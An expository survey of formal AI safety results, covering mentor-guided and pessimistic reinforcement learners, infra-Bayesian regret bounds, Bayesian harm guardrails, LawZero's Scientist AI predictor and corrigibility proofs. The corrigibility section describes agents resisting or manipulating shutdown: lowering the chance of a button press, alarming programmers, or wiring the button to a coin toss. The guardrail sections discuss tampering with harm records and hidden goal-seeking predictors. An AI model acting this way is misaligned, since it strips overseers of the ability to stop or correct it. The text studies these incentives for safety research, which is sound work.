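Cohen, Catt and Hutter design an agent called Mentee that never explores on its own. It sometimes hands control to a mentor, more often when it expects to learn more from watching. They prove that, with probability 1, the rate of handing over goes to zero and Mentee's value ends up at least as high as the mentor's. The proof assumes that the environment is computable, that the mentor's policy is among Mentee's hypotheses, and that the discounting doesn't become ever more far-sighted. In a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a one-in-five chance of holding a permanent trap, Mentee deferred to its mentor on about 7 percent of steps. It outperformed three asymptotically optimal agents and the mentor, which avoided the traps but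 otherwise wandered at random.

The guarantee covers Mentee's reward but not its survival. When Mentee isn't deferring to the mentor, it takes the action that looks best, and it may generalise badly and enter a trap that the mentor never came near.

Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning* covers a much narrower class of environments but bounds the regret itself, traps included. The agent faces a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. At each step it can act or delegate the step to an advisor. It has N hypotheses, and each describes both the environment and the advisor. The theorem requires the advisor to be *ε-sane*, which means two things in every state:

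1. The advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value.
2. The advisor takes an action that is optimal in the long run with probability greater than ε.

The agent uses Thompson sampling, but it takes an action itself only if the advisor has some chance of taking that action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. An action that passes this test must be safe, because a sane advisor never enters a trap. The agent discards any hypothesis whose posterior weight falls below a threshold.

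In the two-door example, the agent has one hypothesis in which the left door is good and the advisor opens it, and another in which the same is true of the right door. Neither door passes the check, so the agent delegates to the advisor, who opens the good door. The expected regret falls from T/2 to zero.

For the general case, Kosoy measures regret on a scale from 0 to 1 and proves that, for γ close enough to 1,

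regret < C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1)]^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4).

Here A is the number of actions, t reflects how much loss a recoverable mistake can cause, and C is an unspecified constant. The agent's horizon, roughly how many steps ahead it takes into account, is 1/(1 − γ). Making the horizon 16 times longer halves the bound on regret and only doubles the bound on the number of delegations, so the advisor is needed for a smaller share of the time as the horizon grows.

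The factor N⁶ is a serious weakness. With ten times as many hypotheses, the agent needs a horizon more than a million times longer to keep the same bound. The agent must also know its discount rate in advance, because its settings depend on that rate.

The theorem depends most on the assumption that the advisor never steps into a trap. All of the agent's hypotheses describe sane advisors, so if a human advisor has even a small chance of stepping into a trap in some state, none of the hypotheses is true and the theorem no longer applies. In support of the assumption, Kosoy argues that for any task people can already do, somebody has the knowledge needed to avoid the traps, and that demonstrating this knowledge is often easier than writing it down. Cohen, Catt and Hutter add that a mentor who can't recognise the danger in a sequence of actions may still avoid it simply because the sequence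 is complicated and unfamiliar. A person watching for mistakes might miss that danger.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

These results all assume realizability, which is hard to believe of an agent in the physical world. No agent can hold an exact model of a world that contains many things more complex than itself. In August 2020, Diffractor and Kosoy, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, proposed a way to weaken the assumption. (Diffractor is the mathematician Alexander Appel.)

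In *infra-Bayesianism*, a hypothesis assigns each action a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can leave some probabilities unspecified. The agent assumes the worst distribution in the set. On the panel of eight buttons, one such hypothesis might be "button 3 pays at least 60 percent of the time". It allows every distribution in which button 3 pays with probability 0.6 or more, and it does not constrain the other seven buttons. The worst-case expected reward is 0.6 for button 3 and 0 for the others, so an agent that believes this hypothesis presses button 3.

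The hypothesis is true even if somebody changes the odds after every press in response to the agent's actions, as long as the odds for button 3 never drop below 0.6. A classical Bayesian would need a hypothesis that predicts the changes.

Appel and Kosoy (2025) prove in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an agent can learn with such hypotheses. They compare its reward with the *maximin value* of a true hypothesis, the highest expected reward per round that the hypothesis guarantees, which is 0.6 in the example. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and the bound holds for each. If "button 5 pays at least 70 percent of the time" is also true and on the agent's list, the agent's average reward has to approach 0.7.

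The main theorem is about an algorithm that estimates the odds in each round and then chooses an action at random, with probabilities that balance reward against information. Over T rounds, with rewards between 0 and 1,

regret ≤ 2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T).

The number β bounds the total error of the estimates, compared with what the true hypothesis allows, and α bounds how much the estimates overstate the reward. The probability that either bound fails is δ. The *decision-estimation coefficient* dec(ε) depends on the list of hypotheses. Roughly, it is the most reward the agent can miss per round when its observations barely distinguish its current estimate from the truth.

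A good estimator must keep both α and β small. Appel and Kosoy build one that works like a betting market, an idea taken partly from logical induction, a theory of reasoning about unproved mathematical statements. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits when the market's odds stray from what the hypothesis allows. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor that kept winning would eventually have more than this total, which is impossible, so the odds cannot keep straying from a true hypothesis.

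Another bettor always bets that the reward will be lower than the market's forecast. If the true hypothesis is that the average reward is at least 0.7, the actual average is 0.8 and the market's forecast is 0.9, then the forecast is consistent with the hypothesis but too high. This bettor makes money until the market corrects its forecast.

For a finite list of hypotheses and finitely many possible observations, the bounds are explicit. With 1,000 hypotheses, a million rounds and δ = 0.001, β is about 14.5 and α about 5,400. Adding the 2,000 from the last term to α gives less than 1 percent of the largest possible reward. The rest of the regret depends on dec(ε). If dec(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the estimator's errors grow slowly enough, the agent's average loss per round goes to zero at a polynomial rate. Appel and Kosoy prove that no algorithm achieves such a rate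 if dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε.

They also apply the theory to robust Markov decision processes, in which nature picks each outcome distribution from a set. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, they prove a regret bound of about √(H²S³AT), ignoring constants and logarithms and with rewards suitably scaled. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). For 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the new bound becomes informative after about 400,000 episodes.

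These results concern how much experience the agent needs. Appel and Kosoy do not address how much computation it needs, and their algorithm for robust decision processes is not computationally efficient. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the same √T growth is an open question.

The theorem still needs at least one useful hypothesis to be true. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true, but its maximin value may be 0, which makes the bound vacuous. A hypothesis has to hold after every possible history. In the two-door example, that includes the history in which the agent opened the wrong door and can no longer earn any reward. So any true hypothesis allows a reward of 0 for every action, and an agent that earns no reward has no regret. Infra-Bayesian bounds therefore don't replace the advisor.

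The benchmark is also lenient when the world is better than the agent's hypotheses guarantee. Suppose the agent's only hypothesis is that button 3 pays at least 0.6, but button 3 actually pays 0.9 and button 4 pays 0.6. An agent that presses button 4 forever has no regret by this measure. Appel and Kosoy don't use the best action in hindsight as the benchmark because, for some robust decision processes, regret against that standard must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

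### How many mistakes a partial theory costs

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy 2025, presented at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory) studies the same idea without probabilities or rewards. A learner sees a series of items and predicts a set of possible labels for each. The true hypothesis also allows a set of labels for each item. A prediction is correct if it includes the label that appears and none that the true hypothesis forbids. In Python code, for example, a learner should allow a digit or a variable name after "2==", but not "#".

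If the learner allows too many labels, it may never observe anything that reveals the mistake. Kosoy proves that, for a finite set of labels, every class of hypotheses falls into one of three groups, depending on whether the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds stays below a constant, grows like √N up to logarithmic factors, or equals N. In classical online learning, where each item has one correct label, the √N group doesn't exist.

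With one simple class of hypotheses, an adversary can force a learner to make at least √N mistakes in N rounds. The labels are 0 and 1, and under hypothesis k, item k always has label 1 while every other item can have either. Suppose N is 10,000. The adversary shows item 1 up to 100 times with label 1. If the learner answers "0 or 1" every time, the adversary can make hypothesis 1 true, so the right answer was "only 1" and the learner made 100 mistakes. If the learner ever answers "only 1", the adversary shows label 0, which makes that answer a mistake, and does the same with item 2. If this happens with 100 items, the learner has again made 100 mistakes.

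The result has been proved only under realizability, the assumption that the true hypothesis is among those considered. Kosoy reports that the classical methods for dropping this assumption don't seem to work here.

### From learning theory to alignment

These theorems belong to a larger programme that Kosoy calls the *learning-theoretic agenda*, which aims to prove that an AI system will do what its users want. The work towards that proof is far less complete than the work on these theorems.

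Its most ambitious component is a theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, posted by Kosoy and Appel in November 2021, uses hypotheses that jointly describe physical states and the results of computations. A construction called the *bridge transform* determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe is running. An agent can use it to find itself in the world as one of those computations. Two companion posts contain proofs of the mathematical claims. The claim that the construction describes real or future agents is a conjecture.

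About a year later, in a review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy reported little progress on its open problems and named the *monotonicity principle* as the strongest objection. Roughly, this principle implies that an agent can never prefer that a computation not run. Yet most people would rather that a mind in agony did not exist. Every solution Kosoy knew of required accepting something philosophically strange. The review also called it a conjecture that sufficiently advanced minds converge on one general type, which physicalism would describe.

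The alignment protocols are at an even earlier stage. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal, Kosoy says the theory could eventually be used to prove that such protocols work, and names "Physicalist Superimitation" as one candidate. It is a sketch of how an AI would use physicalism to identify its user and work out what that user wants. None of the regret bounds above shows that it would work, and they all take the reward function as given.

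### A question about n^(1/3)

Kosoy has also studied computing time, in the simpler setting of predicting the next letter of a sequence. The aim is to find fast predictors that make few mistakes on any sequence with a short description of a suitable kind.

A *zipline program* describes a sequence by interleaving shorter ones, as "ace" and "bdf" interleave to give "abcdef". An *arithmetic repetition system* describes a sequence by copying evenly spaced letters to later, evenly spaced positions, such as letters 0, 3, 6, ... to positions 10, 15, 20, .... Kosoy gives a polynomial-time predictor that makes O(s log n) mistakes on a sequence of n letters, where s is the size of the smallest arithmetic repetition system that describes the sequence. No known polynomial-time predictor has a comparable guarantee for zipline programs.

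The two would be nearly equivalent if copying could always imitate interleaving with only a small increase in description size. Kosoy proved that the smallest copying description is at most about n^(1/3) times larger than the smallest interleaving one, and asked whether that factor was tight. In *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss*, Mayer (November 2026) proved that the factor is not tight, since the correct exponent is 1/4.

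Mayer's upper bound is 2n^(1/4) for every sequence. For a million letters, this lowers the guaranteed factor from about 450 to 63. Kosoy's argument divides the sequence into pieces, each of which adds to the bound, and many short pieces can occur near the beginning. The new proof handles the early positions one letter at a time, which adds less there, and uses pieces only for the rest.

The lower bound comes from sequences built to resist copying. An interleaving program reuses the same parts many times, at positions arranged so that no single copying rule can reproduce many of the random bits that keep appearing. For every large enough n, some binary sequence needs a copying description larger than its interleaving program by a factor of n^(1/4), up to a correction that grows more slowly than any power of n. The correction contains an unspecified constant, and even if that constant were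 1, the bound would show no gap for sequences shorter than about 2^270 letters.

AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models and OpenAI's Codex found the constructions and proofs, drafted the paper, wrote the formal version in Lean and reviewed one another's work. Mayer, who works in Kosoy's research group, chose the question, designed the workflow, and checked the main definitions and statements in Lean, which a proof assistant cannot do. The Lean proofs cover the paper's own argument, except for a few side comparisons that rest on other people's results.

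Kosoy's predictor now has a better guarantee for interleaved sequences, but the answer shows that refining the comparison with copying cannot reduce the extra factor to a power of log n. Whether another polynomial-time predictor can achieve such a factor is still open.

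## Bounds on harm from cautious Bayesian predictors

An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst case that a single hypothesis allows. An ordinary Bayesian agent can be similarly cautious by keeping every hypothesis that is still plausible and acting only if the action is acceptably safe under the most pessimistic of them. If the true hypothesis is among those kept, the agent never underestimates the danger, because the most pessimistic hypothesis predicts at least as much danger as the true one. The main task in the proofs is to show that the true hypothesis remains among those kept.

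### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent with a setting β between 0 and 1. At each step the agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their total weight exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models.

In the two-button example from the hell prior, A gives a reward of 0.1 and B gives a reward of 1, but suppose the hell hypothesis now has a weight of only 0.03. AIXI would then press B, which has an expected value of 0.97. The pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 would also press B, because the other hypothesis alone covers more than 95 percent of the posterior. With β = 0.99, the agent must consider the hell hypothesis too, which makes the worst case for B 0, so it presses A.

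An agent like this has little reason to explore, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor. The agent lets the mentor act when the mentor's policy looks better than the agent's own worst case by a random margin, or when that worst case is 0. Like Mentee, it ends up doing at least as well as its mentor while deferring less and less often. The proof requires realizability for both the world and the mentor, and actual rewards that never fall below some positive minimum.

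The safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, say a chemical spill, and let μ be the true world. The agent's models include one that matches μ exactly until E happens and gives reward 0 forever afterwards. The class contains such a model for every event that a computation within certain time and memory limits can recognise, so the designers don't have to describe E or even think of it.

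Until E happens, μ and its doomed copy make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays at its initial value c. As long as the copy is among the models the agent considers, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore picks another action or, if every action has a worst case of 0, hands over to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the probability of the agent itself ever being the first to cause E is at most

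(1 − β) / (c · w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true world. If w(μ) and c are both 0.01, keeping this probability below 5 percent takes β = 0.999995. Complicated events have a smaller c, so no single β below 1 covers every event.

The theorem is conditional and only restricts who takes the last step towards an unprecedented event. In an example from the paper, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it learns to favour heads, and an outside observer eventually becomes 99 percent certain that the choices don't come from a fair coin. This unprecedented event happens with probability 1. The theorem still holds, because a sufficiently pessimistic agent will usually leave the deciding flip to the mentor. To rule out a catastrophe, the designers must therefore trust the mentor not to cause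 it, even in situations that the agent has created.

### Copying a person cautiously

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies the same caution to an agent that copies a human demonstrator instead of pursuing reward. Its hypotheses are possible policies of the demonstrator. The imitator lists each hypothesis whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all other hypotheses with equal or greater weight. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any listed hypothesis gives that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose with the remaining probability.

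For example, if one listed hypothesis assigns probability 0.7 to left and 0.3 to right, and another assigns 0.5 to each, the imitator goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2.

The true policy stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. With w = 0.01 and α = 0.0005, this probability is at least 95 percent. While the true policy is on the list, the imitator is never more likely to take an action by itself than the demonstrator is to take it, so it never takes an action by itself that the demonstrator would never take.

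The other bounds are much looser. Cohen and colleagues prove that the cubes of the asking probabilities have an expected sum, over all time, of at most

A · (24/w + 12) / α³,

where A is the number of actions. With two actions and the settings above, this is about 4 × 10^13, so the imitator could ask with probability 0.1 on each of 4 × 10^16 steps without violating it. In practice it can do far better. The paper includes a simulated travel agency whose imitator has 531,441 hypotheses about how to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients. Over 20 runs it asked for help about 487 times on average in 32,768 steps, and no client ever quit. If the hypotheses start with equal weights, the theoretical limit for this case is about 2 × 10^50.

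Cohen and colleagues also bound the probability of any bad event, provided the world responds to an action the same way whoever chose it. As the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator, the bound on its probability under the imitator falls, but extremely slowly. For 1,000 steps with the settings above, the bound drops below 1 only when the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is below roughly 10^−1,500,000. A cruder argument gives a stronger bound for short runs. While the truth is on the list, an action's total probability, from asking and acting combined, is at most twice its probability under the demonstrator. Over ten steps, a bad event is therefore at most 1,024 times as likely as under the demonstrator.

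These results also depend on assumptions. Cohen and colleagues name realizability and the choice of α as the main weaknesses. No program is likely to match a person exactly, and a safe α depends on the prior weight of an unknown policy.

### A floor under the truth

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* applies this reasoning to a *guardrail*, a check that blocks another system's proposed action if the risk of harm is too high. Its proof begins with a lower bound on the posterior probability of the true theory.

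Let w be that weight at some moment. For each possible next observation z, let p(z) be its true probability and m(z) the probability that the Bayesian mixture gives it. Bayes' rule changes the weight to w · p(z)/m(z), so 1/w becomes (1/w) · m(z)/p(z). Averaging this over the observations, with their true probabilities, cancels p(z):

Σ p(z) · (1/w) · m(z)/p(z) = (1/w) · Σ m(z) ≤ 1/w.

So 1/w never rises on average. *Ville's inequality* (1939) implies that any non-negative quantity with this property has at most a 1/k probability of ever reaching k times its starting value. The paper compares the quantity to a share price that never rises on average. If the price had more than a 1/k chance of multiplying by k, an investor could expect a profit by buying at the start and selling at that point, which is impossible.

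Setting k = 1/δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true theory never drops below δ times its prior. If the prior is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, then 1/w starts at 100 and has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 2,000, so the true theory's weight always stays above 0.0005 with probability at least 95 percent. The observations don't have to be independent or come from a stable source.

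### From the floor to a bound on harm

Suppose theory i has posterior weight wᵢ and gives a proposed action a probability hᵢ of causing harm. The true theory's harm probability equals its product w · h divided by its weight w. That product can't exceed the largest product among all the theories, and the weight is at least the floor. So with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

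true probability of harm ≤ (largest wᵢ · hᵢ) / (δ · prior weight of the truth).

This bound is valid but conservative. With a floor of 0.0005, a guardrail can certify a risk below 1 percent only if, for every theory, the theory's weight times the probability of harm it assigns is below 0.000005. A theory with weight 0.9 would have to assign harm a probability below about 1 in 180,000. If any theory with a weight of 0.0005 or more predicts certain harm, the bound reaches 1 and is vacuous.

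A second version is more useful. It builds the same kind of list as the imitation learner, with α just below the floor, and uses the highest harm probability given by any theory on the list. An action can now pass even if the theory with weight 0.9 predicts a risk of 0.9 percent. But any theory on the list can block an action by itself, and with α just below 0.0005 the list can hold 2,000 equally likely theories.

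A prior of 0.01 is also generous. Under AIXI's prior, a theory with a 100-bit program starts at about 8 × 10^−31, which puts the floor at 4 × 10^−32. Almost any strange theory that the data haven't refuted could then stop an action. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting a mentor act for a while first, then using the resulting posterior as the new prior. This could raise the floor greatly, but nobody would know by how much, because the floor depends on the weight of an unidentified theory.

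The paper's experiment measures how much reward an agent loses when its guardrail is cautious. The agent plays a slot machine with ten arms for up to 25 pulls, and the machine explodes if a reward is too high. The agent has 1,024 theories about which arms pay well, all equally likely at first. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected very few actions, and the machine often exploded. At intermediate settings, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions. The theorem's guarantee is vacuous at those settings because α exceeds the true theory's prior probability of 1/1,024.

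A limit on the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory would allow many explosions if it accepted a 10 percent risk per pull. If every pull carried that much risk, the probability of an explosion within 25 pulls would be 93 percent.

The list of theories gives some protection against tampering with the records of harm. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another when the system *records* harm. Their predictions match until somebody tampers with the records, so no amount of earlier data can separate them. With a small enough α, both are likely to stay on the list. If tampering is also harmful under the true theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

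These results all assume realizability, meaning that the true theory is on the list. If every theory on the list omits some hazard, the action will be approved even under the most pessimistic one. The harm bound is therefore conditional on realizability, although its proof is complete and short.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A guardrail of this kind needs a trustworthy source of probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train one. The nonprofit LawZero, where Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the harm bound, is scientific director, is developing the design under the name Scientist AI. The worry behind the design is that AI systems may pick up unintended goals by imitating people or by learning to win users' approval.

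The predictor Q estimates the probability of y given x. The correct probability is defined as the one given by the *honest posterior* Pₙ, the exact Bayesian posterior given the n training records. Nobody can compute Pₙ, so training only approximates it.

The training data are *contextualised*, meaning that the designers separate facts, such as direct measurements and proved statements, from things that somebody said. For example, a web page claiming that the Earth constantly accelerates upward becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society made this claim in 2025. During training, the system must also estimate whether the claim itself is true. The aim is to train the predictor to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for this conversion but don't give an algorithm.

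Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that it never favours a predictor because of the effects of its answers. The predictor may learn to forecast those effects, but the developers may not reward it for them, or even pick the version that turned out best in deployment.

One of the paper's examples shows why accuracy alone isn't enough. A number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the published probability of an upward move becomes the real probability, limited to between 1/4 and 3/4. A predictor could forecast 3/4 whenever the number is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above. These forecasts would all be accurate, but they would also pull the number towards 5.

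The formal definition of consequence-invariance is a symmetry requirement. For every way of shuffling possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its shuffled version alike. Bengio and colleagues prove that such shuffles also leave the honest posterior unchanged. In the example, a predictor with this symmetry must treat up and down as mirror images around 0, so it can't steer the number to 5, though it could still steer it to 0. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the training requirement is hard to test or certify from a system's behaviour.

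Separate code decides which answers to release. Its guardrail compares the probability of a designated harm H if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds it. The guardrail measures the difference in *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)), so a rise from 1 to 2 percent counts as 0.70. If the rise reaches a set threshold, the system withholds the answer. The harm estimates come from Q itself, so the system can release a harmful answer if Q underestimates the harm it would cause.

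A predictor is *dangerous* if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit A_safe, compared with withholding every answer. The definition uses the honest posterior's probabilities, which may differ from those in the real world.

### The theorem and its proof

Training starts from random settings and uses randomly chosen data, so it can produce many different predictors. Let νₜ be the probability distribution over predictors after t steps of training, and ν₀ the distribution before training. The *loss* measures how far a predictor is from the honest posterior and is 0 only for an exact match. A *loss band* is the set of predictors whose loss lies in a narrow range, such as 0.30 to 0.31.

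The theorem uses two numbers:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction, in any band at any step.

The paper's Requirement 5.23 is that a finite C_bad exists, and that training never reaches a set of predictors that had probability zero at the start. Theorem 5.26 then gives, at every step t,

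νₜ(dangerous) ≤ C_bad · R_shell.

To prove it, split the dangerous predictors by loss band:

νₜ(dangerous) = Σ νₜ(dangerous | B) · νₜ(B), summed over every band B.

By Requirement 5.23, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most C_bad times what it was before training. By the definition of R_shell, it was at most R_shell before training. Each term in the sum is therefore at most C_bad · R_shell · νₜ(B). Since the probabilities νₜ(B) add up to 1, the sum is at most C_bad · R_shell.

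Bengio and colleagues call the theorem "algebraic once Req. 5.23 is granted". The proof does not use contextualised data or consequence-invariant training, which serve instead to make it plausible that R_shell and C_bad are small. The strength of the bound depends on how small they are. If R_shell is 10^−9, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most 10^−6 when C_bad is 10^3, but the bound is 1, and therefore vacuous, when C_bad is 10^9.

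Requiring C_bad to be finite does little by itself to limit harm. With finitely many bands, a finite C_bad always exists, because no fraction can exceed 1. Even a developer who deliberately selected the most harmful predictors could meet the requirement, with a C_bad so large that the bound excluded nothing. The theorem is correct, but it gives a useful safety guarantee only if the product is small, which is still a conjecture.

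### Why the two factors might be small

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe harm to 100 users. Causing it might require the guardrail to approve 100 dangerous replies to each user, or 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1 percent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction of dangerous predictors would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

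The paper presents this as an illustration and doesn't assume that the errors are independent, an assumption that would be hard to defend. A single mistaken belief, for instance that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors. If 1 percent of predictors held that belief, the dangerous fraction would be about 10^−2.

An appendix replaces the independence assumption with a geometric argument. Suppose the predictors in a band can differ from the honest posterior in 10,000 directions, and only 100 of those directions matter for a particular harm. If errors point in random directions, an average of 1 percent of the total squared error lies in those 100. By the appendix's formula, fewer than one predictor in 10^89 has at least 5 percent of its squared error there. The result depends heavily on the setup. If 1 percent were enough to cause the harm, the formula would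 exclude no predictors. According to the paper, the advantage can also disappear if the loss barely penalises errors in the harmful directions.

The case for a small C_bad rests on consequence-invariance. Since training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world, it does not directly favour dangerous predictors over others with the same loss. It could favour them only through an accidental correlation between danger and something that does affect training, such as gradient size. Bengio and colleagues expect such correlations to be limited, and propose checking whether these features predict danger among predictors with similar loss.

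Neither number can be calculated directly at present. A randomly initialised network almost never has a loss as low as a trained one, so sampling networks at random won't show what fraction of a low-loss band is dangerous. The paper suggests using methods from statistical physics for estimating how common rare states are, and having testers search for dangerous predictors in the bands where training ends up. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

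### When the honest posterior is itself unsafe

The argument also requires that the honest posterior be safe when deployed with the guardrail. It might not be, because the guardrail checks answers one at a time, and many small risks can add up. If each answer raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects accumulated, 1,000 answers would raise them by 10, turning odds of one in a million into about one in 45. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check or assume this condition for each harm and each deployment.

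If the condition fails, better training makes things worse, because successful training ends close to a dangerous predictor. The product C_bad · R_shell is then very unlikely to be small. If the condition holds and the predictor converges to the honest posterior, the deployment becomes safe in the limit without Requirement 5.23. The loss bands are needed only for the imperfect predictors that training produces before it converges, which include every predictor that anyone could deploy in practice.

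The paper leaves several other dangers out of scope:

- people who misuse an honest predictor
- harm from honest mistakes that aren't coordinated
- hazards that the training data don't reveal
- a prior or dataset that somebody has designed to cause harm
- hostile queries
- several predictors that interact
- agents built on top of the predictor.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release, describes the chance of training a dangerous system as "extremely small" under stated conditions, but adds that the case is "not an absolute guarantee". The paper gives no value for either factor for any real system, so the theorem doesn't establish that the chance is extremely small.

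### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that good prediction may itself produce an agent with goals. In a discussion of *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one commenter replies that developers normally make predictors by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating, not by trapping an agent in a box and asking it for forecasts. But the best-fitting model may still be a *consequentialist*, a system that chooses its outputs for their effects, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb.

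That discussion bears directly on C_bad, although it isn't about Scientist AI. If generality lowers the loss and general predictors tend to have goals, then training favours dangerous predictors even though it never rewards consequences. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden agent would have to either show up in the predictor's stated explanations or make coordinated errors about harm. Such errors increase the loss, and the paper argues that they are rare among predictors with the same loss. This account of what a hidden agent would have to do is reasonable, but it relies on the same two conjectures as the theorem.

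A related worry is that a predictor might make the world easier to predict. According to the paper, each training run uses a fixed set of records, so nothing the predictor causes can improve its score in that run. But later runs may include records of what happened after deployment. The theorem covers one run at a time, so it doesn't address how a sequence of predictors might change the data that later ones learn from.

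Another objection is that a system may know things its answers don't reveal, a problem researchers call *eliciting latent knowledge*. The design requires the predictor to express its intermediate reasoning as statements in ordinary language, and to give each statement a probability that affects the final answer. Bengio and colleagues concede that this solves only part of the problem, since some knowledge might never be put into words. They argue that the theorem doesn't require a full solution, because it defines danger by the consequences of a predictor's answers, and hidden knowledge matters only if it changes those answers.

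Critics may also doubt that a system that only predicts could compete with one that runs experiments and uses tools. Bengio and colleagues would put those activities in separate code, with explicit goals that people can audit and a guardrail that can stop the code. The predictor's theorem doesn't cover the combined system. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique that praises the earlier harm bound as a precise first step, makes a similar point about governance, arguing that no theorem about a predictor's training can establish that nobody will later build an agent around it. LawZero is already researching such agents.

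## Proofs about agents that accept shutdown and correction

The operators of an agent will want to be able to stop it. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to prevent this, because it can usually achieve more while it is running. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with attempts to correct it or switch it off. They looked for a goal that would make an agent corrigible and did not find one. Later proofs make more progress by assuming more about the agent, the human or the world.

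### Utility indifference

In the model that Soares and colleagues use, an agent acts once, observes whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again. The programmers have two utility functions. U_N scores ordinary work and U_S rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them so that

1. the agent shuts down if somebody presses the button,
2. it has no incentive to prevent a press,
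3. it has no incentive to cause one,
4. it builds helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too, and
5. it otherwise maximises U_N.

The obvious way to combine the two utility functions is to use U_S if the button is pressed and U_N otherwise. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 from working and 4 from shutting down. Lowering the chance of a press from 50 to 10 percent raises its expected utility from 7 to 9.4, so it will give up some utility to do that. If shutting down is worth 20 instead, it will try to get the button pressed, perhaps by alarming the programmers.

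*Utility indifference*, an idea from Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, keeps the two cases balanced. After a press, the agent receives U_S plus a correction that depends on its first action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

After a press, the expected value of U_S plus f(a) equals E[U_N | no press, a], which is also what the agent expects if nobody presses the button. The agent therefore has no incentive to change the chance of a press. It also obeys a press, because f(a) is fixed by then and only U_S can still vary. The first requirement is proved, and so is the fifth in the limited sense that, when choosing a, the agent behaves exactly like a U_N maximiser that is sure nobody will press the button.

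An agent that behaves this way won't prepare for shutdown. In one of Soares and colleagues' examples, it writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machinery obey the shutdown button takes any extra effort, the agent leaves that feature out, so it fails the fourth requirement.

The second and third fail because the agent can gain by linking the button to a chance event. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches the toss, it expects 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so E[U_N | no press] rises to 10 and the agent builds the arm. For the same reason, it would dismantle an arm that pressed the button on heads. This example refutes the claim that utility indifference solves the whole problem.

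Carey and Everitt prove in *Human Control* (2023) that utility indifference still gives a weak form of obedience under several conditions. One condition is that the agent can obey at the second step whatever it did at the first, so the proof does not cover an agent whose first action disables the shutdown machinery. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) adds a penalty term and reports that the resulting agent meets six similar requirements, but whether it meets the two about pressing and disabling the button depends partly on how engineers build the physical machine.

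### Learning algorithms that ignore interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) is about agents that learn by trial and error while a human sometimes overrides them. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or get a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human carries the robot back in. If the reward is 10 for fetching and 6 for sorting, the interruptions cut the average reward for going outside to 5, and the robot may learn to stay indoors.

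Whether it does depends on the learning rule. *Q-learning* estimates the value of an action from the reward plus the value of the best next action, even if the robot then does something else. An override therefore leaves the estimate for going outside at 10. *Sarsa*, another standard algorithm, uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next, so its estimate falls to 5.

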